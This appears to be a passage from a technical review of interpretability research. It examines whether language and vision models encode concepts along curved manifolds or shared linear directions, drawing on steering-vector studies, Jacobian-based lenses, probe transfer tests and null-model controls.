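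Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting activation paths resembled the fitted activation curve, with R² values of 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, compared with 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23 for straight lines. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line. The search was restricted to 32 of the 64 fitted dimensions, but its only objective was to reproduce the outputs, so this is better evidence that the curvature affects the model's outputs.

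They found a fold like the hairpin's in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Some positions that are far apart have activations that are close together, so straight-line distance between activations was almost uncorrelated with distance along the output curve (r = 0.06), while distance along the activation curve correlated with it almost perfectly (r = 0.99). However, they calculated the "output" probabilities for positions from distances between activations, so some of this agreement follows from the definition.

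### Cosine similarity and distance along the manifold

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds* offers a theory of why distances along an activation manifold might reflect distances between a concept's values. It scales every representation of a feature to length 1 and considers cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two representations. The main assumption is that, for values close together, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them and falls as they move apart:

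cosine similarity = g(d²)

The function g has to be smooth and the same everywhere on the manifold. For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, a short step between values moves the representation by about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up many short steps gives

length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length along the concept

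On the ideal weekday circle, the factor is 0.898 per day, the arc length from before. Cosine similarity is not proportional to distance. It falls from 1 to 0.62 after one day, −0.22 after two and −0.90 after three, so the drop differs from day to day. Adding up the short steps still recovers the number of days.

Modell and colleagues tested the prediction on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on twentieth-century years in GPT-2. For dates, distance along the estimated manifold correlated at 0.97 with distance around the calendar. The evidence for colours was weaker. Years appeared in almost exactly the right order, but the distances between them were not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were further apart. When the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99.

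The result for years calls for caution because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed. Any smooth curve that does not cross itself matches some scale perfectly, since one can define the distance between two values as the length of the curve between them. The same freedom lets a suitable change of coordinates straighten every smooth curve. A match is informative only if the scale is simple and the researchers either fix it in advance, as with the calendar, or confirm it on another model.

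The paper also suggests a reason why models' representations might be curved. If activations lie on a straight line, a linear readout can only return a linear function of the concept's value, c. If the activation is (c, c²), a linear readout can return any weighted sum of c and c². Curvature in the encoding map may therefore help later layers compute more with linear operations.

### Concepts with only a few values

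A finite set of points has no curvature or derivative until someone fits a curve through it. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds* treats a feature with m separate values as m points, not as a curve. The spline in *Manifold Steering* is built to pass exactly through every average activation, so its perfect fit is no evidence for the shape between them.

Reach also changes meaning for separate points, where it is half the smallest distance between any two, because the midpoint of the closest pair is equally near to both. For the seven days on a circle of radius 1, the reach is 0.43, whereas the reach of the circle is 1. The value 0.43 depends only on the spacing of the days and would be the same if they lay on a straight line with the same gaps.

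Inputs that fall between the usual values can provide evidence for a curve. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations moved along the circle towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. This suggests that the space between the days has some meaning, although the plot shows only two dimensions. The result is also relevant to Gupta and colleagues' view that models treat weekdays as seven separate states.

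Researchers can also measure how far a constant displacement misses without fitting a curve. They add the step from Monday to Tuesday onto Tuesday and measure the distance from the result to Wednesday. On an ideal circle, this error is 87% of the distance between neighbouring days. For months, it is 52% of the distance between neighbouring months. Both errors are about twice the tangent error, because the tangent at Tuesday points midway between the directions of the step from Monday and the step to Wednesday.

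If a concept has many values, as age does, researchers can test a fitted curve more strictly. They can leave out the activations for age 40, fit the curve to the other ages, and check whether it predicts the average activation for 40 better than the midpoint between the averages for 39 and 41 does.

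## Whether a concept keeps the same direction from context to context

A readout can be exactly linear over a long distance in every context and still have a different direction in each. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) is exactly linear within 10 units of (10, −10) and within 10 units of (−10, 10), but its gradients at those two points are perpendicular.

If a smooth readout has curvature at most L, its gradients at two activations differ by at most L times the distance between them. At a tolerance of 10%, the guaranteed validity radius along a gradient w is 0.2‖w‖/L. Over that distance the gradient changes by at most a fifth of its length, so it turns by at most 12 degrees. But two texts that involve the same concept may differ in topic, wording and length, which can put their activations many such radii apart. If the concept has the same direction in both, something other than differentiability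 must explain it.

### Two and three in digits, fingers and spheres

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this in 46 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. They studied ten changes of concept, such as 2 → 3, clean → dirty and dog → horse. They divided the images for each change into "regimes" that look very different from one another. For 2 → 3, the regimes were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots.

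Photographs rarely come in exact counterfactual pairs, so the researchers paired each image of a 2 with an image of a 3 from the same regime, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance between activations. Their direction-consistency score is the cosine between one pair's displacement and the mean displacement of all the other pairs in the regime, averaged over pairs. The cross-regime version compares displacements in one regime with the mean displacement from another. A score counted as above chance if it was significantly higher than the score for randomly chosen pairs of images, after correcting for the number of tests.

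| Change | Above chance within a regime | Above chance across regimes | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 100% | 99.3% | 0.89 |
| Young → old | 100% | 94.6% | 0.53 |
| Ancient → modern | 100% | 81.7% | 0.57 |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% | 0.59 |
| 2 → 3 | 100% | 46.9% | 0.68 |
| Dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% | 0.52 |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% | 0.38 to 0.89 |

Sonthalia and colleagues call it "fragmented linearity" when a concept's direction is consistent within each regime but agrees little between regimes. They suggest that dogs and horses don't show this pattern because each animal's shape looks similar in a photo and a sketch, whereas a handwritten 3 and three raised fingers look almost nothing alike.

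The last column compares encoders using Kendall's τ, which is the share of encoder pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. For 2 → 3, τ is 0.68, so in about 84% of pairs the encoder with the higher within-regime score also had the higher cross-regime score.

### What the within-regime score requires

The mean displacement in a regime equals the mean activation of the 3s minus the mean activation of the 2s, however the 2s and 3s are paired. If the two means differ, individual displacements will point along this difference on average. Random pairs score close to zero because they are as likely to run from a 3 to a 2 as from a 2 to a 3.

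So the test behind the 99.1% result is close to checking whether two values of a concept have different average activations. Handwritten 2s and 3s differ in their average pixels, so almost any encoder that keeps some information about the image should pass.

Matching images by closeness can also raise the score. Suppose activations are single numbers, with the 2s at 0 and 1 and the 3s at 0.1 and 1.1. The closest pairing gives displacements of 0.1 and 0.1, which point the same way. The other pairing gives 1.1 and −0.9, which point in opposite directions, although the mean is still 0.1. The researchers did not match the random pairs by closeness, so some of the gap between the real score and the baseline could come from the matching. A stricter baseline would split the images of 2s into two random halves and match those by closeness too. With 100 images per value the effect is probably small,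 but a significance test can detect small effects.

The size of the score is more informative than whether it beats chance. An encoder trained with ordinary image labels scored 0.45 for handwritten digits. At that score, the part of a typical displacement that differs between pairs is twice as long as the part the pairs share.

The cross-regime test is much harder to pass, because the means can differ along unrelated directions in the two regimes, but scores of only 0.03 to 0.05 counted as above chance for the label-trained encoder. These scores understate the agreement between regimes, since the random part of each displacement lowers them too. Dividing a cross-regime score by the within-regime score of the regime that supplied the displacements roughly corrects for this and gives the cosine between the two mean directions.

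In CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, the direction from dots scored 0.29 on spheres, and spheres scored 0.72 on themselves, so the cosine is about 0.40. The reverse comparison gives 0.21/0.51, or 0.41. The same calculation for all pairs of regimes gives these ranges for 2 → 3:

| Encoder | Within-regime scores | Cross-regime scores | Estimated cosine between mean directions |
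|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained | 0.45–0.59 | 0.03–0.05 in 4 pairs, at chance in 8 | 0.06–0.11 in those 4 pairs |
| CLIP | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 | 0.15–0.41 |
| SigLIP, also trained on captions | 0.65–0.86 | 0.17–0.54 | 0.26–0.72 |

CLIP passed the test for all 12 ordered pairs of regimes, so its fragmentation score is zero. Yet its directions for the same change are 66 to 81 degrees apart. They share a component, but they are too far apart to be well described as a single direction for 2 → 3.

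This calculation also affects the correlation between the two kinds of linearity. An encoder with less random variation in its displacements scores higher both within and across regimes, even if the angles between its mean directions stay the same, so some of the correlation is arithmetic. Arithmetic does not explain all of it, because the cosines of those angles are also larger in CLIP and SigLIP than in the label-trained encoder.

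A low pass rate doesn't prove that the directions are separate, because most of the cross-regime tests could easily miss a weak shared component. About nine in ten of them involve attributes such as dry and clean, for which the researchers had only 30 images per value in each regime.

A shared direction also doesn't have to represent the concept the researchers had in mind. In MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, the number directions for dots and spheres have a cosine of about 0.5, but neither shows detectable agreement with the directions for digits or fingers. Three dots cover more of an image than two, as do three spheres, so the shared direction could track covered area rather than number.

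Sonthalia and colleagues also classified images in one regime using the mean direction from another, with five labelled images per value to locate the midpoint between the two classes. Accuracy tended to be higher in encoders with higher cross-regime scores (τ between 0.53 and 0.77 for the three changes they plot). This check is useful because having separated means in each regime would not be enough for an encoder to pass it.

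### The best direction for a concept in each context

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) asked a similar question about readouts in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 50 concepts, they listed words that appeared only in texts expressing the concept and measured how much probability each model gave those words.

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector v to an activation. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits at that activation, p the model's probabilities for the next word, and r a list with a 1 for each concept word and a 0 for every other word. To first order, the probability of the concept words changes by

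σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by p. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how much v changes the logits relative to one another. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept words. It equals 0.5 when P is 50% and about 0.1 when P is 1%, so the same change in the logits has a fifth of the effect in the second case. Alignment is how well the change in the logits singles out the concept words.

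Only alignment concerns whether v points in the right direction for the concept. Because responsiveness comes from the softmax, it would vary between contexts even if the model's logits were perfectly linear and the concept had the same direction in every context.

To test the local approximation, they moved activations along 64 random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128. The predicted and observed Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the output probabilities change, agreed closely over the whole range. But the predicted divergence grows with the square of the strength, by a factor of about 180,000 from the weakest step to the strongest, so predictions that look close on that scale can still be off by a sizeable percentage at any one strength. Random directions also mostly miss the few directions to which the output is sensitive, whose effective number was between 23 and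 47 out of several thousand.

They then estimated the direction with the highest alignment for each concept, separately in eight neutral contexts. In early layers, the best directions for one concept were nearly perpendicular across contexts. In later layers they were more similar to each other, and more similar than the directions for different concepts, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. The best direction from one context, when used in another, achieved less than 0.1 of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 0.4 in later ones.

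### How much of the disagreement comes from the estimator

The locally best direction is not the gradient. Shafran and Geva compute it as

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the concept words' total probability, G measures how sensitive the output is to each direction, and λ is a constant that stabilises the calculation. The inverse magnifies the parts of the gradient in the directions that affect the output least.

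Suppose G is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01. The gradient is (0.1, 0.01) in one context and (0.1, −0.01) in another, so their cosine is 0.98. With λ = 0, the best directions are proportional to (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and their cosine is −0.98. That cosine rises to 0 at λ = 0.1 and 0.92 at λ = 1. Nearly identical gradients can therefore give nearly opposite best directions, and a reported cosine depends on λ. Comparing the plain gradients would show how much of the disagreement the inverse creates.

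The word list is another source of variation, because the gradient gives most weight to words that are likely in the current context. For refusal, the gradient might be close to the direction for "cannot" against "can" in one text and "won't" against "will" in another. At the last layer, the logits have the same Jacobian in every context, apart from normalisation, but these two gradients would still point in different directions unless the model used parallel vectors for the two pairs of words. Park and colleagues tested at that layer whether the vectors for such pairs are parallel.

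The transfer test measures a direction's predicted effect in the new context instead of comparing angles, but it compares that effect with the effect of the best possible direction for that context. With thousands of coordinates to adjust and only a few likely words to separate, the best direction can fit details of the context that have little to do with the concept. A direction with 0.4 of the best direction's predicted effect may therefore still be useful.

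The strongest evidence that context matters does not depend on this estimator. Shafran and Geva also built one ordinary steering vector per concept from the difference between average activations, and applied it in 16,000 contexts from web text. They then compared the top and bottom quarters of cases on each of the three factors. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Where alignment was low, the vector made the concept words *less* likely. So the local Jacobian correctly identified contexts in which a fixed vector would have the wrong sign.

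Even a single prompt can contain both kinds of context. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the vector for green had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" but only 0.14 at the final position.

Yet one of their methods relies on sensitive directions that contexts share. They averaged G over contexts and trained linear probes restricted to the 128 directions with the greatest average sensitivity. Used as steering vectors, these probes raised the median steering score by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma), though median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Averaging would not have helped if the sensitive directions had been unrelated from one context to the next. But these probes often did no better than the simple difference between averages.

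### What survives averaging

A concept's average direction across contexts can be useful even when its directions in any two contexts agree poorly. Suppose these directions share a common component but otherwise vary independently, and any two have a cosine of 0.2. The average of eight directions then has a cosine of 0.37 with the direction in a new context. The average of 1,000 has a cosine of 0.45, which is close to the limit, the square root of 0.2. If the pairwise cosine is only 0.01, the limit is 0.1.

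Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged Jacobians in this way. They studied relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from an activation s at "Davis" to a final activation from which it predicts "trumpet". They approximated this computation by

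F(s) ≈ β W s + b

W is the average Jacobian at eight example subjects, b is the matching average offset, and β is a constant. The result is a *linear relational embedding*. The test is whether it gives the same top word as the full model for other subjects. A Jacobian would always exist for every subject, but that doesn't guarantee that the average of eight will work for other subjects.

The approximation matched the model for a majority of subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. It also did better than a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method tested agreed with GPT-J more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 of the chief executives correctly.

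Inverting the approximation also gives a change to s that should turn one answer into another. The success of these edits correlated strongly with how well the approximation predicted the model's answers (R = 0.84) when the settings were chosen to give the best edits.

The average Jacobian underestimated how much the output changed between subjects, so the approximation needed a scaling constant β, whose best value in GPT-J was 2.25. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to normalisation, which removes changes in scale. An ordinary first-order approximation would use the Jacobian unscaled, with β = 1. The subjects therefore share something closer to a set of directions than to a linear approximation that is accurate over the distance between them.

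Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) give another reason for β in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They rewrite the approximation as the average output for the example subjects plus β times a term that depends on the new subject. Without the larger β, the average dominates and the approximation gives much the same answer for every subject. This can look like success if the model's own answers vary little. When they asked OLMo-3-7B where people had studied, its first word was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so always answering "University" would have matched the model 59% of the time. For morphology, such as forming plurals, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the average Jacobian alone worked nearly as well as the version with an offset, so a constant answer can explain less of that success.

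Whether a relation has a shared linear map depends heavily on the training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations appeared together in the training text. The average count correlated at 0.82 with the success of edits. They preferred this measure to how often the map's answers matched the model's, because a model that keeps predicting one word is easy to match. Edits almost always worked once the average count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose earlier versions are public, these thresholds held at every stage of training they tested.

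This is good evidence that the shared map is not a consequence of smoothness. All the versions of OLMo are equally differentiable, but the map for a given relation appears only after a model has trained on enough relevant text. The evidence is correlational, though, and three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size.

Rohweder and colleagues found that they could predict much of the variation in how well the linear relational embedding works for different relations without using the relation itself. They computed Jacobians for the neutral prompt "{} is known for", applied them to the activations for people, countries and other subjects, and recorded how highly the model's answer to the real question ranked in the resulting list of words. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the embedding's success rate, which ranged from 87.5% for capital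 cities to 7.5% for people's fathers. They conclude that linearity depends largely on whether the subject's activation already makes the answer prominent. They chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored, so the success rates are somewhat optimistic.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged over much more varied contexts. Their Jacobian lens uses one matrix per layer, which is the Jacobian from that layer to the final one, averaged over 1,000 prompts and all pairs of an earlier and a later position. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

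The lens averages the Jacobian over prompts because the Jacobian for one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with the particular use of the concept in that prompt. Golden's linear systems instead use separate matrices for every prompt. The lens multiplies the averaged Jacobian by the whole activation and leaves out the constant term, so unlike a Taylor expansion, it does not approximate the model's output near an activation. The evidence for the lens therefore has to come from whether the words it produces are informative.

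When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the response. Removing the part of the activations that the lens picks out left the model fluent but made complex reasoning harder. In roughly the first third of the layers, however, the lists were mostly unreadable. Shafran and Geva found the least agreement between contexts in early layers, so one explanation is that averaging across contexts retains little there.

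The follow-up work suggests this is only part of the explanation. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) changes how the lens computes derivatives. It treats the normalisation factor as a constant and replaces the true slope of Swish with the sigmoid, the same wrong slope as in Golden's frozen systems. It also halves the contributions that pass through products of two terms.

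These changes made the early layers much more readable. For a prompt about the athlete Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 instead of layer 20. On 30 questions that required an intermediate step, removing the new lens's direction for the intermediate answer usually reduced accuracy more than removing the old lens's direction did. Readability improved more in larger models and did not improve in the smallest ones.

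So early layers do contain directions that keep their meaning across contexts, but averaging the true derivatives is not the best way to find them. This further weakens the link between useful directions and differentiability, because the modified slopes do not give the best linear approximation at any point.

The lens does not work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that in all 11 layers tested it did worse than the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to the activation. At each of the first seven layers, at least a thousand words ranked above the correct answer. The test used fewer sequences than the original 1,000, but increasing the number from 30 to 150 hardly changed the result. GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than the models on which the lens has worked well.

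### Predicting whether one steering vector is enough

If a concept has nearly the same direction everywhere, one steering vector should work in most contexts. Agreement between activation differences is one sign of this, and researchers can check it before steering. Braun linked this agreement to reliable steering and found a second predictor, how well activations with and without the behaviour separate along the steering vector.

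Braun also built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others. A low cosine between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that they do different things. If the output is sensitive to only a few dozen directions, as Shafran and Geva found, two vectors can have the same effect while differing in almost all the other directions.

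Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, separated two causes of disagreement. (Rank-1 steering uses a single vector.) For each of 20 concepts, they combined five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per layer. They defined the concept's granularity as the average cosine between differences for the same question, divided by the average cosine between all differences.

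Suppose a concept's differences have an average cosine of 0.6 within the same question. If the overall average is 0.5, the granularity is 1.2, and the concept's direction is nearly as consistent across questions as within one. If the overall average is 0.2, the granularity is 3, and the direction changes from question to question, as in fragmented linearity but with questions in place of visual regimes. A low granularity does not guarantee that the differences agree, however, because a concept with an average cosine of 0.1 both within the same question and overall has a granularity of 1.

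Concepts with higher granularity had a lower best steering score (r = −0.46) and needed more trials to get close to it (r = 0.44). The first correlation accounts for about 21% of the variance, so most of the difference between concepts has other causes, including the choice of layer. Searching only the 15 layers in which the activation differences agreed most reduced the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by 39.8% on average, and barely changed the best score. The restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept.

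Robertson and colleagues argue that a single vector can often steer concepts that seem impossible to steer, and that earlier studies missed these vectors because they tested only one fixed layer and strength. If they are right, a failed steering experiment is not enough to conclude that a concept lacks a shared direction.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains unreliable steering while keeping one fixed direction for each concept. In this account, there are more concepts than dimensions, so their directions overlap. The difference between a text's activations with and without a concept is then a sum of contributions from several concepts.

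In the plane with two neurons, a cat adds (1, 0), a question adds (0, 1) and a happy mood adds (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) could therefore mean that the text became happier, or that it gained both a cat and a question.

For each text, Gao and colleagues treat this difference as the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector usually has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can promote or suppress the concept, depending on its direction. They prove that the axis and the steering vector are not enough to predict which will happen, because different combinations of concepts can produce the same axis.

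Gao and colleagues tested the account on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama 2-7B. If similar axes led to similar outcomes, two texts with similar differences should need similar steering strengths before the concept appears. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. This can be reconciled with Braun's result, because Braun compared whole datasets and they compared individual texts. Agreement can predict how well a vector works on average without predicting which texts it works on.

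However, a missing correlation only weakly supports the cylinder, because noise or a curved readout would also remove the correlation. The proof is also limited to predictions made from the axis and the steering vector alone, whereas the model's output depends on the whole activation and the rest of the prompt.

In another experiment, they shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to a text's own axis. The concept then appeared only at higher strengths, although the text also stayed coherent for longer. They take this as evidence for the perpendicular plane. A simpler explanation may be that the perpendicular part contains some of the direction that all the texts share. The steering vector averages over many texts, while the axis comes from one text and includes whatever else changed in it.

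## Tests that differentiability alone does not pass

A linearity test is evidence for the hypothesis only if a smooth network with no fixed direction for the concept could fail it. The four tests below meet this condition. In the additivity row, f(a, b) is the activation for a text in which one concept has value a and another has value b, with 0 as the baseline value of each.

| Test | What it measures | What differentiability guarantees | Result that would refute linear encoding |
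|---|---|---|---|
| Finite change | Error of the linear prediction when the concept moves from one real value to another | The relative error goes to zero as the step shrinks, if the slope is not zero | The error exceeds the stated tolerance at the concept distance |
| Transfer | How well a direction found in some contexts predicts the change in others | Directions agree when the contexts' activations are close enough together | In more distant contexts, the direction does no better than a random one |
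| Additivity | Length of f(a, b) − f(a, 0) − f(0, b) + f(0, 0), divided by the concept distance | The ratio goes to zero as both changes shrink | The ratio exceeds the tolerance for real values of both concepts |
| Causal use | Whether moving the activation along the direction changes the output as a real change of concept would | A short step changes the output in proportion to its length, if the slope is not zero | A probe reads the concept, but neither adding nor removing it along the direction has the expected effect |

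A failed test refutes only the claim it tests. If the causal test fails, for instance, the concept may still have a fixed direction that the model doesn't use.

The finite-change test needs steps of a realistic length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares activations on correct prompts with activations on shuffled versions of them. One of its controls rescales the steering vector to the size of that difference, because a much longer vector could change the answer in a way that no real prompt would.

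### Two smooth encoders

Suppose a concept has strength a and the context has value b, both between 0 and 1. An additive encoder produces the activation (a, 0, b). A rotating encoder produces (a cos(πb/2), a sin(πb/2), b), so the concept's vector turns 90 degrees as the context goes from 0 to 1.

Both encoders are smooth. If a = 1 and the context moves from 0 to 0.01, the linear approximation of the rotating encoder is off by only 0.7% of the predicted change. The rotating encoder also passes the finite-change test for the concept, because in any one context the activation is exactly proportional to a. The differences appear when the context changes:

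| Quantity | Additive encoder | Rotating encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Concept's displacement at b = 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Concept's displacement at b = 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Cosine between the two | 1 | 0 |
| f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Its length divided by the concept distance | 0 | 1.41 |

If both changes shrink from 1 to 0.01, the rotating encoder's last figure falls from 1.41 to 0.016. A researcher who tested only tiny changes would therefore find additivity in both encoders.

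An ordinary probe can also fail to reveal the difference. In the rotating encoder, the weights (1, 1, 0) return the exact strength of the concept at both b = 0 and b = 1, so a probe trained on both contexts makes no mistakes. If the training data leave out the combination a = 1, b = 1, the probe that separates the remaining examples by the widest margin has weights (1, 0, 0). The unseen activation (0, 1, 1) then scores 0, and the probe wrongly classifies the concept as absent. With the same weights, the additive encoder's activation for that combination, (1, 0, 1), scores 1.

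The additivity measure is the concept's displacement in one context minus its displacement in the other, so it is stricter than a cosine, which ignores length. If the displacement grows from (1, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0), the cosine is 1 because the direction is unchanged, but the additivity ratio is also 1 because the change is as large as the original displacement. Park and colleagues' displacement claim allows such changes in length, so researchers should report separately how much of the difference lies along the displacement and how much is perpendicular to it.

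### Additivity in trained models

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) approximates each image's activation as a sum of one vector per concept value, such as one for its shape and one for its colour. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, these sums explained 40–60% of the variance, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The trained encoders beat the baseline on every dataset. The scores cover only the part of the activation that linear probes for these concepts use, so they don't measure additivity elsewhere.

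Uselis and colleagues then trained probes on a tenth of the possible combinations and tested them on unseen ones. The probes were more accurate on encoders with more additive activations. An untrained CLIP network had low additivity and low probe accuracy.

A theorem also links additivity to transfer. Suppose every probe trained on a suitable subset of concept combinations classifies all the others correctly, and all these probes assign the same probabilities. Then the activations must be exactly additive, and the displacements for different concepts must be perpendicular. The proof assumes two-valued concepts and a standard method of training the probes. Unlike smoothness, the theorem gives a reason to expect additivity in models that generalise well, although real models meet its conditions only roughly.

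Some tasks require representations that aren't additive. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts saying that the time between, for example, January 13 and March 13 is the same as the time between May 13 and a date the model has to supply. The model needs the offset between the first two months. A vector that depends only on this offset has the same average for every first month, so it can't be part of any single month's contribution.

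Arora and colleagues split the activation at the last word into an overall mean, a term for each month, a term for each pair of months and a term for all three. For two concepts with two values each, the pair term is plus or minus a quarter of the additivity measure. The split is an exact identity, so it works for any function, including a random one. Additivity is therefore a substantive claim only if the researcher fixes the list of concepts in advance. Otherwise, anyone could count each interaction as another concept and call the result additive.

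### Readable but unused

The same experiment distinguishes information the model causally uses from information a probe can decode. All three pair terms varied in an orderly way with the difference between their two months. Subtracting the term for the first and second months around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, but subtracting either of the other pair terms had little effect. A probe could therefore read two differences between months that the model hardly used at that position. Control experiments suggested that this orderly variation can arise simply because the months appear in the same prompt.

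From layer 18 onward, the term for all three months varied with the correct answer. Keeping only this term and the mean gave higher accuracy than leaving the activation unchanged. This is strong evidence that the model uses this term, since the edit discarded everything else at that position.

A model may use a direction even if removing it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which two neurons copy the same input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Setting one neuron to 0 never changes the output, because the other still copies the input. But setting it to 1 when the input is 0 does. Researchers should therefore try to insert a concept as well as remove it. They also have to restrict the form of the intervention, because even untrained networks pass the test when it allows unrestricted nonlinear maps.

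### Null models

A null model lacks the structure that a researcher claims to have found, and goes through the same analysis. Each null addresses a different alternative explanation:

- Random directions, as long as the concept's direction, show how much the output changes under any push of that size. They should vary in the same way as real activations, because directions drawn evenly from the whole space mostly miss the few to which the output is sensitive.
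- Shuffled labels keep the activations but break their link with the concept. They show how well a probe can do by overfitting.
- Untrained networks of the same architecture show how much of the result comes from the input and the design.
- Smooth random functions with matched curvature show how much comes from smoothness alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple way to compare a result with results from many null models. If k of B null models score at least as well as the real model in the same analysis, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 100 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

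Researchers can match the trained network's curvature by building the random functions from cosines. The function cos(wz + c) has a typical slope proportional to w and second derivative proportional to w², so w sets the ratio of curvature to slope. They would measure this ratio in the trained network and draw random values of w to match it.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a test close to this null. They passed two numbers between −1 and 1 through 256 random cosines and then through an untrained ReLU network, but did not match the curvature to a trained network's. Once the random network had about 100 output neurons, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. A rich enough random function is therefore enough to produce high probe accuracy.

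A random smooth function built from cosines also passes a transfer test between similar contexts, but fails when the contexts are far apart. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the frequencies of their cosines with a standard deviation of 3. With very many such cosines, the directions for one number at two values of the other that differ by D have a cosine similarity of exp(−9D²/2), which is 0.96 at a distance of 0.1, 0.32 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 1. Sonthalia and colleagues used contexts as different as raised fingers and handwritten digits, so agreement between them is much harder to explain by smoothness.

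Kutluozen and colleagues proposed predicting the activation from the concepts, instead of the concepts from the activation. In the random network, a linear function of the two numbers explained only about 20% of the activations' variance. In a network trained to report the numbers, with a penalty on large weights, it explained 99%. Without the penalty, it explained 78%, although the probe was just as accurate.

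This reverse test measures how much of the variance in activations the chosen concepts explain, so a low score does not refute the linear representation hypothesis. If a model represents 1,000 independent concepts along perpendicular directions of equal length, each explains only 0.1% of the variance, even though all are perfectly linear.

### Tests on untrained networks

Kutluozen and colleagues also compared DINOv3, a vision encoder, with untrained copies of it. They drew the same scenes of people and animals in two visual styles and probed for the figures' positions.

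| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in positions that a probe explains | 88% | 33% |
| Variance in activations that positions explain | 18% | 2% |
| Probe's correlation with positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Probe's correlation with positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Animals only, other style | 0.76 | about 0 |

Tuning the probe better raised the untrained network's first score from 33% to 66%, so the accuracy gap depends heavily on how researchers fit the probe. The transfer result for animals is harder to attribute to the architecture. Untrained networks did show some transfer for people, perhaps because large figures change similar parts of the picture in both styles.

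On two standard sets of artificial images, probes did better on the trained encoder than on the untrained networks, but the trained encoder had a lower reverse score. The untrained networks' activations varied along only a few directions on these images, so the concepts could easily account for much of the variance. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can therefore mislead if the overall spread of their activations differs.

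*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to emotional pictures in a dead salmon. The paper compared probes in the language model BERT with probes in 100 copies of the model that had new random weights. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than those in the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those in the random copies only in the middle layers.

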